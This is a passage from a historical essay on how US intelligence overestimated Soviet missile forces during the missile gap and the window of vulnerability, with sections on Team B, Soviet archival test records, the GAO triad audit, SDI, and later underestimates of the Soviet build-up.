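| Late 1957 | CIA | 1960 | 100 | 2 at year's end | 24 planned |
| Early 1960 | CIA | End of 1960 | 36 | 2 | 24 planned |
| February 1960 | NIE | Mid-1961 | 140–200 | 4 | 65 planned |
| August 1960 | Air Force | Mid-1961 | About 200 | 4 | 65 planned |
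| August 1960 | Army and Navy | Mid-1961 | About 50 | 4 | 65 planned |
| June 1961 | NIE | Mid-1961 | 50–100 | 4 | 65 planned |
| September 1961 | NIE | September 1961 | 10–25 launchers | 4–10 | 57 |

Counts of the Soviet ICBM force differ slightly. The CIA history gives four launchers in both mid-1960 and mid-1961, the Arms Control Association counts two missiles deployed at the end of 1960, and other accounts give about ten by the autumn of 1961. These differences are small compared with the forecasting errors. The Air Force's first forecast for 1960 was about 250 times too high, and the CIA's was about 50 times too high. Even the estimate that ended belief in the gap was probably somewhat high. According to the Arms Control Association, the United States never had fewer deployed ICBMs than the Soviet Union during the supposed gap.

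The errors were smaller for later years. The February 1960 estimate forecast 350 to 450 Soviet launchers in mid-1963, and the Air Force forecast 640, but there were only 91. Those forecasts were four to seven times the actual number, compared with 35 to 50 times for mid-1961. The Soviet Union was building an ICBM force, but later and more slowly than the agencies expected. The exaggeration was worst for the years that the Gaither panel and others had called the most dangerous.

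### Why the forecasts were so high

Many of the forecasts described what the Soviet Union could build at full effort, not what it probably would build. Such worst-case estimates are useful in planning, but readers easily mistake them for predictions. In January 1960 Thomas Gates, the defence secretary, told Congress that the administration was for the first time presenting what the Soviets probably would do, and he concluded that there was no missile gap. A year earlier his predecessor had said that the Soviets could soon have three times as many missiles as the United States. At a Senate hearing a week after Gates's testimony, Lyndon Johnson demanded to know why the basis for the estimates had changed.

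Johnson had reason to be suspicious, since an administration accused of neglecting defence had apparently made the problem smaller by redefining it. Estimating what the Soviets would probably do was still the better method, but its figure for mid-1961 was at least 35 times too high because the Americans had almost no evidence about Soviet plans. The agencies had seen the Soviets repeatedly test their first ICBM, the SS-6, and assumed that they would deploy it widely. But the SS-6 needed enormous launch facilities and fuel that could not stay in the missile for long, so Moscow fielded only a handful and waited for the better SS-7.

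The comparison was also uneven because it set a projection of possible Soviet production against the number of missiles the American government had planned and budgeted for. A fair comparison would have used an estimate of what the United States could build at full effort. The Gaither panel had in effect provided one when it proposed raising the first American ICBM force from 80 missiles to 600.

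Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, encouraged the mistake. In February 1959 he announced that his country had organised the mass production of ICBMs, and CIA analysts accepted this as fact in a paper that June. He also boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages. According to the Arms Control Association, when his son asked why he exaggerated, he replied that the important thing was for Americans to believe in Soviet power. But people who believe such a bluff may respond by building more weapons.

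The Air Force stood to gain from high estimates of the Soviet force because its generals wanted several thousand ICBMs of their own, and its estimates were usually the highest. Intelligence officers at Strategic Air Command argued that the Soviets were hiding missiles in barn silos and medieval monasteries, which was very hard to disprove. In 1960 an interagency group examined about 95 suspected sites and confirmed only the known test range.

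But the Army and the Navy also stood to gain from their estimates, because they competed with the Air Force for money and a small Soviet threat helped their case. Few people at the CIA or in the Air Force took these low estimates seriously, partly for that reason and partly because the head of naval intelligence had refused for years to believe that the Soviets had exploded an atomic bomb. Yet the Army and Navy estimates came closest to the truth. An agency's interest in an estimate is a good reason to check its evidence, but does not show that the estimate is wrong.

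Not all the pressure for higher numbers came from people with budgets to protect. *Memorandum From Briber to Killian* reports that the chemist George Kistiakowsky, later Eisenhower's science adviser, thought one missile estimate gave too conservative an impression. The estimate credited the Soviets with ten ICBMs in 1959, and Kistiakowsky was responsible for a qualification that allowed for up to 100 by the end of that year.

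The high estimates also spread more widely than the doubts about them. Analysts at RAND, a research institute that worked mainly for the Air Force, tested their conclusions against what they thought were cautious assumptions of 150 or 250 Soviet missiles. They received only Air Force intelligence and did not know that other agencies were predicting 50. In Congress, the main critic of Eisenhower's missile policy was Senator Stuart Symington, a former Air Force secretary with presidential ambitions. In 1958 an executive of Convair, which made the Atlas missile, told Symington that the CIA, which had detected only six Soviet ICBM tests, was missing most of them. The executive reasoned that Convair had to test a missile at least 20 times before it was ready, so the CIA's count and the forecast of 100 Soviet missiles by 1959 or 1960 could not both be right. He took this as evidence against the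 count, although it was the forecast that was wrong.

John F. Kennedy made the missile gap an issue in the 1960 election, saying on television in October that the Soviets would be ahead in missiles in the early 1960s. Day, in *Of myths and missiles*, rejects the common excuse that nobody had told him otherwise, because Allen Dulles, the director of central intelligence, had briefed him on Soviet missiles in July. Day's point is fair, but Kennedy could not have learned from the briefing that there was no gap. In the estimate issued on 1 August, Dulles favoured a projection of 400 Soviet ICBMs by mid-1963. When Kennedy asked how the American programme compared, Dulles referred him to the Defense Department.

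Better photography could have settled the matter sooner. According to the CIA's history of the U-2 (1992), Eisenhower stopped the flights over the Soviet Union in March 1958, after a Soviet protest, and did not resume them until July 1959. He also held back because he wanted arms talks to succeed and, later, because he did not want to worsen a crisis over Berlin. After October 1957 the U-2 made only six more overflights in 32 months, and the last ended on 1 May 1960, when the Soviets shot down Francis Gary Powers. As long as large areas had not been photographed, the Air Force could argue that the missiles were there.

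Some evidence against a large force was available without photographs. Roland Inlow, a CIA analyst, estimated from the American programme that 500 operational missiles would require up to 500,000 construction workers and numerous factories. Nobody had seen signs of activity on that scale. The CIA still kept its forecasts high because analysts found it hard to decide how long to wait for evidence before concluding there was nothing to find.

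Satellites resolved the problem. The first successful Corona photographic satellite, in August 1960, provided useful coverage of more Soviet territory than all the U-2 flights combined, although its pictures were much less sharp. By the summer of 1961, better coverage had shown that many suspected missile sites were either not missile sites or barely under construction. Oleg Penkovskiy, a Soviet colonel spying for the CIA and the British, had also reported that Khrushchev's missile force was mostly a bluff. In the September 1961 estimate, the agencies counted 10 to 25 launchers and expected no marked increase in the following months.

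When talk of a missile gap spread in 1958, Eisenhower asked his staff secretary, Andrew Goodpaster, to find out what had happened to the bomber gap. Goodpaster reported that the estimate had depended on a chain of assumptions about factories and production rates. Eisenhower had the advantage of knowing about the U-2, but any official with access to old estimates could have checked, as he did, how the last forecast had turned out.

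### What the United States bought

Bird and Bird recount that the Soviet tests of 1957 led Washington to start or speed up about a dozen strategic attack programmes at once. The forecasts behind these programmes were wrong, but some of the purchases may have been sound anyway. The Gaither panel had described a surprise attack by Soviet bombers as a present threat, and even 150 bombers might have destroyed a force parked on a few undefended airfields. Keeping crews on alert and building warning radars made sense against that danger and against whatever missile force the Soviets eventually fielded.

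The case for Polaris was stronger still. The panel valued it because submarines that an enemy cannot find do not need to match the enemy's missiles one for one. Licklider (1970), in *The Missile Gap Controversy*, notes that Eisenhower's spokesmen generally conceded a missile gap but denied a "deterrence gap", by which they meant that Soviet missiles could not wipe out the American forces in a single blow. Licklider thinks the deterrence gap was the one that mattered. The best-known advocate of this view outside government was Albert Wohlstetter of RAND, who argued in 1959 that deterrence depended on how much force would survive an attack, not on which side had more missiles. He still relied on the inflated forecasts to judge how soon the danger would arrive.

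This reply justifies the types of weapons the United States built better than it justifies how quickly it built them or how many. With an accurate count, the United States could have built its submarines and radars more slowly. It might also have fielded fewer Atlas missiles, its first ICBMs, which it retired by 1965. The Soviets successfully tested an ICBM before the Americans did, but avoided much of that expense by deploying only a few SS-6s.

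The largest question about how many weapons to buy concerned Minuteman, a solid-fuelled ICBM that could be kept in an underground silo and launched within minutes. Its silos made it hard to destroy, so there was a case for it too that did not depend on a gap, but that case did not settle how many were needed. The Air Force wanted thousands. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, settled on about 1,000, and the last of them entered service in 1967. By most accounts, some White House advisers thought several hundred fewer would be enough, and McNamara chose the number partly because he doubted that Congress and the Air Force would accept a lower one.

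The Kennedy administration prepared its first full missile budget in the last months of 1961, after the September estimate, so it could not justify 1,000 Minutemen by pointing to an existing Soviet lead. It could still justify them as the hedge described earlier, against what the Soviets might build next. McNamara gave that defence in a speech in San Francisco in September 1967. He conceded that the United States would not have needed so large an arsenal if it had had accurate information about Soviet plans, but claimed that ordering it was reasonable because that information was lacking in 1961.

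The claim is plausible for the decision to accelerate Minuteman in early 1961, when the agencies still expected hundreds of Soviet missiles. It is weaker for the total number bought, because the United States bought the missiles over several years while it was counting Soviet launchers by satellite, and it could have stopped sooner. In 1967 President Johnson, who had attacked Dulles over the yardstick in 1960, told an audience that satellite photographs had shown the earlier guesses to be far off and that "we were building things we didn't need to build."

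McNamara also said in 1967 that the Soviet build-up was partly a reaction to the American one, and the timing fits this. The Soviets had 38 ICBM launchers in mid-1962 and 91 a year later. By about 1970 they had overtaken the United States, having built faster than American analysts had come to expect. Soviet leaders had seen the Americans plan for 1,000 missiles and expose Khrushchev's bluff, and either would have given them a reason to build.

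But Minuteman cannot have started the Soviet programme. The SS-7 was already in flight tests by early 1961, and American satellites photographed its launch sites under construction that summer, before McNamara had decided how many Minuteman missiles to build. In May 1961, Penkovskiy called the missile gap a hoax, but he warned in the same report that the Soviet Union would eventually have many missiles, because the whole economy served a single party and millions of people were working on them. The American build-up probably made the Soviet one larger or faster, but the launcher counts can't show by how much, because that depends on what Soviet leaders and designers were trying to achieve.

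## Soviet records and American audits of the “window of vulnerability”

By the mid-1970s the Soviet missile force was large and growing. American intelligence agencies had satellite photographs of the silos and knew roughly how many missiles of each type were in them. They knew much less about how accurate the missiles were, or why Moscow wanted so many warheads. That uncertainty gave rise to the claim that in the 1980s the Soviet Union would be able to destroy nearly all of America's land-based missiles in a single attack. People who believed this called the period a "window of vulnerability", and the phrase helped win support for a new generation of American weapons. Researchers have since read Soviet test records, and government auditors have examined the new American weapons.

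### How the window was supposed to open

When each missile carried one warhead, an attacker who aimed two warheads at each silo, in case one failed or missed, used two missiles to destroy at most one. Missiles with several warheads that could hit separate targets reversed this disadvantage, because one missile could now threaten several silos. The United States had them first, and by the mid-1970s its ICBMs carried about 2,200 warheads. The Soviet Union fielded its first such missile in 1974 and was soon adding about 500 warheads a year. Its largest missile, the SS-18, carried eight warheads and later ten. The 1972 arms agreement did not limit multiple warheads.

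Podvig (2008), in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't*, quotes a common form of the claim, that the Soviets would soon be able to destroy about 90 per cent of American ICBMs by firing as few as 210 of their own 1,400. If each missile carried ten warheads, 210 missiles would carry 2,100, enough to aim two at each of the 1,000 Minuteman silos and still keep most of the Soviet force in reserve.

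An attack on missile silos requires accuracy as well as numbers, because a silo is a reinforced shaft that can survive a nuclear explosion unless the warhead bursts within a few hundred metres. In 1974 the American agencies thought that the new Soviet missiles were accurate to about 470 metres at best, and that the next generation, in the early 1980s, might be accurate to 280 metres. By the end of the decade they were much more alarmed, and projected that by 1988 no more than about 17 of the 1,000 American missiles would survive an attack with two warheads per silo. They expected about 670 of some 1,250 Soviet missiles to survive a similar American attack, partly because they believed that Soviet silos were very hard.

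The rest of the argument was political. The ICBMs were the only American missiles then accurate enough to destroy Soviet silos. A president who had lost them could still attack Soviet cities, but the Soviets would have enough missiles left to destroy American cities in return, so he might not retaliate. If Soviet leaders expected this, they might take more risks in a crisis even if they never fired a missile. On this view, the danger would begin in the early 1980s and last until the mid or late 1980s, when the United States would field accurate missiles that could survive an attack.

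Some American experts objected at the time that no Soviet leader could rely on such a plan. In December 1980 the intelligence agencies judged that the submarines and bombers alone could destroy more than 70 per cent of Soviet economic value. An official could therefore accept the forecast about silos and still reject premise 3.

### Team B

Critics of the CIA, among them Albert Wohlstetter, had been saying for some time that it underestimated Soviet weapons. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel of outsiders, agreed with them. In August 1975 its chairman proposed that independent experts examine the same secret data as the government's analysts to see whether they reached different conclusions. William Colby, the director of central intelligence, put the board off, but his successor, George H. W. Bush, agreed to the proposal in 1976.

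The board and Bush set up three groups, one each on the accuracy of Soviet missiles, low-altitude air defences and Soviet objectives. The Harvard historian Richard Pipes led the third, which is the group people usually mean by "Team B". According to the minutes, published as the CIA's *First Meeting of Team B on Soviet Strategic Policies and Objectives* (1976), Pipes hoped to recruit Paul Nitze, who had already argued in print in January 1976 that the Soviets could come out of a nuclear exchange with the larger remaining force.

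The fullest official review is the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode Concerning Soviet Strategic Capability* (1978). The committee thought outside review was a good idea but found that the choice of members had predetermined the outcome of Pipes's panel. The panel also spent much of its effort attacking old estimates, although the advisory board and Bush had agreed that it would write alternatives to parts of the current one. The agencies made matters worse by sending fairly junior specialists to debate well-known authorities, and someone leaked a garbled, one-sided version to the press. In a separate statement, Senator Gary Hart called the exercise camouflage for a political effort to make the estimate bleaker. He pointed out that the agencies could already register dissents and that the Defense Department had more people working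 on the official estimate than the CIA did.

Team B influenced the official estimate, but less than press reports claimed. The reports said it had turned the estimate around "180 degrees", which the committee denied. Podvig finds that after 1976 the agencies generally estimated the accuracy of the first Soviet multiple-warhead missiles at about 400 metres, compared with 470 earlier. The agencies also became more pessimistic about Soviet aims, and wrote that Moscow wanted to be able to "fight, survive, and win a nuclear war".

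The exercise still has defenders. The National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025) reprints parts of Pipes's report and argues that American analysts still make some of the mistakes it identified, such as judging each Soviet weapon in isolation. This criticism of method is fair, but looking at all of a rival's programmes together does not reveal their purpose. Pipes's group was also no better at forecasting than the analysts it criticised. It expected perhaps 500 Soviet Backfire bombers by early 1984, but there were 235.

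The Senate committee was kinder to the two technical groups, which it said had made a constructive contribution. But it was judging how they worked and did not try to decide whose estimates were right. The air-defence group had written that it was "not inconsistent with current evidence" that the Soviets could already stop most or all low-flying bombers. Hafemeister (1997), in *Reflections on the GAO Report on the Nuclear Triad*, quotes this as an example of worst-case analysis. Patchy evidence rules out very little. Auditors later found that Soviet air defences had improved far less than American officials projected.

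### Accuracy as the Soviets measured it

Vitalii Kataev advised the Communist Party's secretary for the defence industry from 1974 to 1990. He kept copies of official documents and his own notes, which are now in the Hoover Institution's archive at Stanford. The papers include test results, which Podvig compared with the American estimates.

The most important American error began in October 1977, when the Soviet Union started testing improved versions of its SS-17, SS-18 and SS-19 missiles. American analysts apparently mistook these for the next generation, which they had not expected for several years, and estimated their accuracy at 220 to 280 metres. Soviet planners, who had the test results, put it at 350 to 400 metres. The Soviet Union did not decide to develop missiles accurate to 220 metres until 1983, and it fielded them in 1988.

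These figures are for circular error probable, or CEP, the radius of a circle around the target within which half the warheads land. Silos are so hardened that a difference of about 130 metres determines whether most of them survive, even against a weapon with 30 times the power of the Hiroshima bomb.

If a warhead destroys a silo whenever it lands within a distance R, the chance that it lands close enough is

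1 − 0.5^((R/CEP)²)

When R equals the CEP, this comes to one half, as it should. Suppose that a half-megaton warhead destroys a silo if it lands within 320 metres, which is roughly what standard blast formulas give for a silo that can withstand 1,500 pounds per square inch. Suppose also that 85 per cent of warheads work. With a CEP of 400 metres, R/CEP is 0.8 and its square is 0.64, so a working warhead has a 36 per cent chance of landing close enough. Allowing for failures, each warhead has a 30 per cent chance of destroying the silo. The silo's chance of surviving two warheads is 0.7 × 0.7, or just under a half.

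| Accuracy (CEP) | Whose figure | Chance that one warhead destroys a silo | Silos surviving, out of 1,000, with two warheads aimed at each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 220 m | American, upper estimate of accuracy | 65% | 120 |
| 280 m | American, lower estimate of accuracy | 51% | 240 |
| 350 m | Soviet, better result | 37% | 390 |
| 400 m | Soviet, worse result | 30% | 480 |

Because the formula squares the ratio, silo survival is very sensitive to missile accuracy. A missile with 1.8 times the error leaves four times as many silos intact. With the American figures, the attack destroys 76 to 88 per cent of the silos. The official estimate in 1981 was similar, at 75 to 80 per cent, rising to about 90 per cent by the mid-1980s. Podvig also used a simple model, with the same assumptions about hardness and reliability, and reproduced the official results when he used the official accuracy. The agencies'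 method was sound enough, but there was an error in their inputs.

Podvig's conclusion that the Soviet force never had the capability to destroy most of the Minuteman missiles is a little too strong. By 1984, on Kataev's numbers, the improved missiles carried about 5,500 warheads, far more than the 2,000 that such an attack would need, and the table suggests that they might have destroyed half the silos or somewhat more. Some 400 to 500 American ICBMs would probably have survived even a well-executed attack in the mid-1980s. Podvig calculates that the Soviet force barely reached in 1991 the capability that American intelligence had reported ten years earlier. So the threat to the silos was real and growing, but it was much smaller than the agencies believed and came about a decade later.

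The first multiple-warhead missiles, deployed from 1974, were worse still. Their accuracy was 650 to 700 metres, so about 80 per cent of silos would survive two of their 0.4-megaton warheads. The agencies' original estimate of 470 metres therefore already overstated the missiles' accuracy, and the revision to 400 metres after Team B increased the error.

The agencies were also wrong about how well the Soviets could protect their missiles. American estimates of the hardness of Soviet silos ranged from 5,000 to 25,000 pounds per square inch. According to Kataev's figures for 1979, only 24 per cent of the silos could withstand 1,500 pounds per square inch, and 41 per cent could withstand no more than 150. Podvig calculates that about 300 Soviet ICBMs would have survived an American first strike that year, and that the number then fell as American missiles improved, whereas the agencies had expected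 it to rise.

Kataev's papers are one official's collection, and their accuracy figures need some care. Soviet documents recorded the maximum error, which Podvig converted to CEP by dividing by 2.3. The test missiles also flew only about 6,300 kilometres, while the American silos were 8,000 to 9,000 kilometres away. Missiles usually become less accurate with distance, so they would probably have been less accurate against the silos than in the tests. Still, in 1985, when the American programmes were already well under way, US intelligence revised its figure for the SS-19 from 220 metres to about 390, which is within the range in Kataev's papers.

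### What Soviet planners wanted

The accuracy of Soviet missiles does not by itself show why the Soviets built them, and Podvig argues that they mainly wanted to be able to retaliate. They designed their missiles to launch within about three minutes of a nuclear attack on the silo, tested electronics against radiation, and kept working on mobile missiles despite repeated failures. They also built early-warning radars and a command system meant to work during an attack. They tested a guided warhead that would have been far more accurate, but shelved it in 1980.

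The scale of the force had less to do with strategy. The Soviet government approved three different multiple-warhead missiles largely to satisfy the design bureaus and to save money on converting silos. It planned to reach 6,200 to 6,500 ICBM warheads in the early 1980s and stay at that level. In 1981 and 1982, American analysts assumed that the steady growth they saw would continue and predicted about 10,000 warheads by 1988.

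This evidence is convincing for the 1970s but less so for the 1980s. Better accuracy was a main goal of the missiles first tested in 1977, and the guided warhead came back in 1984. A state that only wants to threaten cities does not need to land warheads within 220 metres of their targets. Soviet planners may have wanted this accuracy to attack silos in retaliation, or simply to keep up with the Americans, but the documents do not rule out an interest in counterforce.

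Soon after the Cold War, a Pentagon contractor, the BDM Corporation, interviewed former senior Soviet officers, analysts and weapons designers for a study finished in 1995. Burr and Savranskaya (2009) published the study and summarised its findings in *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*. In 1968, a Soviet Defence Ministry study concluded that the country could not win a nuclear war even if it struck first. One general recalled a 1972 exercise at which the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, heard that an American attack would kill 80 million of his citizens. When officers asked him to press a button that would launch missiles in reply, he trembled and asked whether this was definitely an exercise.

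Nearly all the people BDM interviewed believed that the United States was preparing a first strike. Part of their evidence was the vulnerability of American missiles, which also worried the Americans. Soviet satellite photographs showed American silos that were close together and poorly protected. Soviet commanders reasoned that missiles so easy to destroy must be meant for firing first.

According to the interviews, Soviet leaders wanted more ICBMs than the United States had because they feared falling behind. They also kept open the option of pre-emption, meaning a strike on an enemy who seemed about to attack, until Brezhnev renounced it in 1980. BDM's analysts criticised American officials for taking the danger of pre-emption too lightly, but this was a different danger from the one in the window argument. A leader who expects to lose his missiles may fire them early, and more accurate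 American missiles would have given Soviet leaders a stronger reason to do so.

The officers also had a stake in the story. They were recalling events up to 30 years old, after their side had lost, and they tended to blame the weapons industry, which by their account delivered more missiles than the armed services had asked for. Andrew Marshall, the Pentagon official who commissioned the study, was not entirely persuaded that industrialists had so much influence. But Kataev worked on the industrial side, and his papers also describe a programme driven largely by its own momentum. Pipes still insisted in 2003 that the evidence had proved his panel right about Soviet strategy. Soviet military doctrine did call for seizing the advantage if war came, but this does not show that Soviet leaders thought they could survive such a war, let alone that they would risk one because American silos were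 vulnerable.

### A new missile in the old silos

The main American answer to the window was the MX, later named Peacekeeper, a ten-warhead ICBM accurate enough to destroy Soviet silos. President Carter planned to move 200 of the missiles among 4,600 shelters in Nevada and Utah, so that the Soviets would not know where to aim and would have to hit every shelter. Opposition in those states was strong, and the Reagan administration dropped the plan. Congress was not convinced by the administration's alternative, Densepack, which would have placed silos so close together that the first explosions would disable the warheads that followed.

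In 1983 a presidential commission under Brent Scowcroft, a retired general, reported that a disarming Soviet attack was virtually impossible. It also recommended putting MX missiles in existing Minuteman silos. The Air Force deployed 50 there, starting in 1986.

The MX therefore failed premise 4, at least as an answer to the window. The silos were as vulnerable as before, and each now held a more valuable target, since two Soviet warheads could destroy ten American ones instead of three at most. An MX that could not survive an attack was useful mainly if the president launched it before Soviet warheads arrived. Advocates could still defend it as a threat to Soviet silos or as something to trade in arms talks, but those were different reasons for buying it. The timing was also poor, because the first missiles entered service when the window was supposed to be closing.

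### The audit of the triad

In April 1990 the House Foreign Affairs Committee asked GAO, then called the General Accounting Office, to evaluate the programmes that had followed, which covered all three parts of the nuclear "triad" of bombers, land-based missiles and submarines. GAO put their cost at about $350 billion over the weapons' lifetimes. Eleanor Chelimsky, the assistant comptroller general whose division carried out the study, told the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs that her staff had drawn on some 250 technical reports and more than 200 interviews (*Evaluation of the U.S. Strategic Nuclear Triad*, 1994). They found no comparable Pentagon study from the previous three decades, and the government had bought the weapons without systematically comparing them with one another.

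In her prepared testimony in *The U.S. Nuclear Triad*, Chelimsky (1993) said that officials had overstated the window in three ways. They ignored the submarines and the bombers on alert, which would have retaliated with thousands of warheads. They used only the highest estimates of Soviet accuracy, explosive power and reliability. And they left out the early-warning systems that would have given the president time to respond.

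GAO also calculated the losses itself, using American intelligence data on the most lethal Soviet missiles. *Triad Hearing Follow-up* (Chelimsky, 1993) explains that GAO staff assumed that no Soviet warhead would disable another, that every warhead would explode at the best height, and that the United States would launch nothing until the attack was over. Even under these assumptions, more missiles survived than officials had claimed, though the exact number remains classified.

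Whether the programmes were reasonable at the time depends partly on what Washington knew. Nobody there could have read Kataev's papers in 1980, but everyone knew about the submarines. The early-warning argument is weaker, because a president who relies on launching before the warheads land may start a war over a false alarm. It was sensible to want a force that did not need to be launched in a hurry, but the submarines already provided one.

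The audit was favourable about the Navy's new Trident D-5 missile, which was also part of the build-up. It found that the D-5 was about as accurate and reliable as the MX, had a more powerful warhead, and could destroy hard targets equally well. GAO found no present or foreseeable way to locate the submarines that carried it, and day-to-day communications with them while submerged were about as fast and reliable as those with the silos. The D-5 therefore did what the MX was supposed to do. This comparison is easier in hindsight, since the D-5 was still in development when the MX went into its silos, but waiting a few more years would have mattered little if the window of vulnerability did not really exist.

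GAO was hardest on the B-2 bomber. Twenty aircraft would cost $44.4 billion to acquire, and each warhead they delivered would cost two and a half to five times as much as one delivered by a D-5 missile. The Air Force had justified the aircraft by pointing to Soviet air defences that, according to GAO, the Soviets never deployed. GAO's public statements give no separate price for the MX, but GAO did question how well its performance was known. The Air Force had based its accuracy figures on fewer than 25 test launches, and the Pentagon refused to give the auditors critical data on the warhead's reliability.

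The Pentagon accepted some of the findings and disputed others. It objected that old intelligence projections always differ from later knowledge. Chelimsky replied that random errors should fall in both directions, whereas the Pentagon had greatly overstated the threat in the vast majority of cases and had rarely, if ever, understated it. Her reply is strong but not conclusive, because GAO examined weapons that the government had decided to develop, and a high estimate of a threat is more likely to lead to a new weapon. Its sample would therefore contain too many overestimates even if American intelligence as a whole erred equally in both directions. The audit does show that the threat estimates used to justify these programmes were badly inflated.

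Caspar Weinberger, Reagan's defence secretary, did not dispute that. Hafemeister, a physicist who had worked on the hearing for the Senate committee, quotes Weinberger as answering in 1993, "You should always use a worst-case analysis in this business." This is the insurance argument, and it has some force when the possible loss is a nuclear war. But worst-case analysis is a poor way to choose between weapons, because planners who assume the worst about silos, bombers and submarines at once will want to replace all three. GAO found similar reasoning among officials, who often cited a future breakthrough in detecting submarines as a reason to spend more on bombers and land-based missiles, although they had no evidence that one was coming.

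### Did the build-up win anyway?

Weinberger also answered that the United States won the Cold War. If the build-up forced Moscow to make concessions or exhausted the Soviet economy, it may have been worth the money even though the window did not exist. People most often credit the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), or "Star Wars", with these effects. SDI, which President Reagan announced in March 1983, was a research programme on defences against ballistic missiles, including space-based weapons.

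Peter Schweizer's *Victory* (1994) is one of the best-known statements of this view. Such accounts hold that SDI moved the competition into advanced technology, where the United States had the advantage, and that Soviet leaders sought agreements and eventually gave way because they realised their economy could not keep up. The strongest evidence is from the Reykjavik summit of October 1986, where Mikhail Gorbachev offered far-reaching cuts in offensive weapons, then withdrew the offer when Reagan refused to limit SDI. His withdrawal is hard to explain if he thought the programme harmless. A year later the Soviets stopped insisting on limits and signed a treaty eliminating intermediate-range missiles, although Reagan had given up nothing on SDI.

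Podvig's *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?* uses Kataev's papers to examine the Soviet government's response to SDI. In July 1985 the government approved two large programmes of missile defence and space weapons. Most of the projects already existed, even though the programmes look like the race that Schweizer describes. The weapons ministries had grouped these projects as an answer to SDI to protect their funding. The government did not commit to deploying any of the new defences. Most projects never got beyond paper research, and Podvig finds no evidence that the effort added noticeably to the burden on the Soviet economy.

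Skif, a space-based laser meant to attack satellites, shows how quickly the enthusiasm faded. The project dated from 1976, and in 1985 the government ordered a test spacecraft in a hurry, even though it would carry no working weapon. After Reykjavik, officials worried that a weapons test in orbit would embarrass their negotiators, and in February 1987 they cancelled the experiments that looked most like one. The spacecraft was launched that May but failed to reach orbit because of a software error. By September, work on its successor had stopped.

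By then Soviet engineers had found cheaper ways to counter SDI. They could shorten the engine burn, during which a missile was easy to track, spin the missile so that a laser could not heat one spot, add decoys, or attack the American satellites. Most of these measures used proven technology. The government approved a programme of them in the summer of 1987, and Podvig argues that confidence in them allowed Gorbachev to stop insisting on limits to SDI. The Soviets could offset each dollar of American spending for much less than a dollar.

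Podvig's account fits the timing better than Schweizer's. If SDI had forced concessions, Soviet positions should have softened after 1983, but they were essentially unchanged when talks resumed in 1985. Soviet officials did not prominently discuss moving resources from military to civilian use until about 1988, after the main decisions on SDI. However, Kataev's papers record the weapons industry's proposals better than Gorbachev's private fears. Podvig himself reports that Soviet leaders were extremely concerned about the burden of military spending and doubted that they could restrain their own industry if SDI went ahead. SDI may therefore have given Gorbachev one more reason to want an agreement. But it also strengthened those in Moscow who opposed one, and the dispute over SDI blocked the cuts on offer at Reykjavik.

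The intermediate-range missiles that the United States deployed in Europe from 1983 are better evidence for bargaining from strength than SDI is. They could reach Soviet territory within minutes. Moscow walked out of arms talks over them, and later gave up its own missiles of that class to have them removed. They worked as a bargaining chip because they existed and Washington was willing to trade them. Reagan was never willing to trade SDI.

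Washington tried something similar with the MX. In June 1992, Presidents Bush and Yeltsin agreed to eliminate all land-based missiles with multiple warheads, including the MX and the SS-18 (Chelimsky 1992, *Unclassified Summary Statement on the GAO Triad Project*). That would have been a real return on the money, though the Soviet Union had already collapsed. The resulting treaty never took effect. The United States retired its MX missiles anyway, and Russia kept some of its SS-18s.

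Some of the Soviet countermeasures also outlasted SDI. In 1987 designers proposed a warhead that would glide through the atmosphere to avoid American defences, and they flew it twice in 1990. Russia tested it again in February 2004, this time in response to the missile defences the United States was then deploying.

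## Threats that were underestimated

Between the false alarms over the missile gap and the window of vulnerability, American officials underestimated the Soviet missile build-up. From the mid-1960s the Soviet Union built missiles much faster than successive defence secretaries told Congress it would. This is the best evidence that governments do not always invent gaps, and there have been other surprises since 1945.

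### Fifty-one forecasts

Albert Wohlstetter, the RAND strategist who had relied on the inflated forecasts of the 1950s, later made the best-known attempt to measure the errors that followed. In *Is There a Strategic Arms Race?* (1974), he went through the "posture statements" in which the defence secretary presented his programme to Congress each year from 1962 to 1972. The public versions described Soviet plans in general terms, but Wohlstetter used the exact figures, which the Pentagon had just declassified. He preferred them to intelligence estimates because the secretary used them directly to justify American weapons.

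He took every long-range forecast of Soviet missiles and bombers that he could check against deployments up to mid-1972. He left out short-term forecasts that mostly covered launchers already under construction. That left 51 forecasts, each with a low and a high figure.

| Soviet weapon | Forecasts | Midpoint too high | High figure too high | Average midpoint, as a share of the actual number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
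| ICBM launchers | 11 | 0 | 2 | 67% |
| Submarine-launched missiles | 15 | 1 | 3 | 74% |
| Heavy bombers | 14 | 1 | 2 | 91% |
| Medium bombers | 11 | 0 | 2 | 77% |
| Total | 51 | 2 | 9 | |

The actual number was never below the forecast range, fell within it about nine times, and was above it the other 42. These figures understate the forecasters' error, because many of the missiles already existed or were under construction when they wrote. If one counts only the launchers the Soviets had not yet started, they built three times as many for ICBMs as the midpoint forecast and twice as many for submarine missiles.

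The early forecasts were fairly accurate. In February 1962 McNamara predicted that the Soviets would have between 350 and 650 ICBM launchers by mid-1967, and they had about 570. But in April 1965, when they had roughly 200, he told an interviewer that there was no sign they wanted a force as large as the American one. Between October 1966 and October 1967 the number rose from 340 to 720. In January 1968 he reported that increase and predicted that the Soviets would slow down.

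Wohlstetter thought that embarrassment over the missile gap had pushed officials from overestimating Soviet missile numbers to underestimating them. Many American strategists also believed that about 200 missiles were enough to deter an enemy by threatening its cities, and they assumed that Soviet leaders agreed. When Soviet construction paused, perhaps because of the winter, advisers thought the build-up was ending. Wohlstetter added that during the missile gap, the agencies had overestimated Soviet ICBMs but underestimated the medium-range missiles aimed at Europe, and that by 1963 the two errors roughly cancelled out.

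The score of 49 out of 51 is less decisive than it looks. The forecasts overlapped and came from two secretaries watching one build-up, so a single wrong belief about Soviet aims could have produced dozens of low figures. The bomber forecasts were low for a different reason. The Americans expected the Soviets to scrap old aircraft, but the Soviets kept them.

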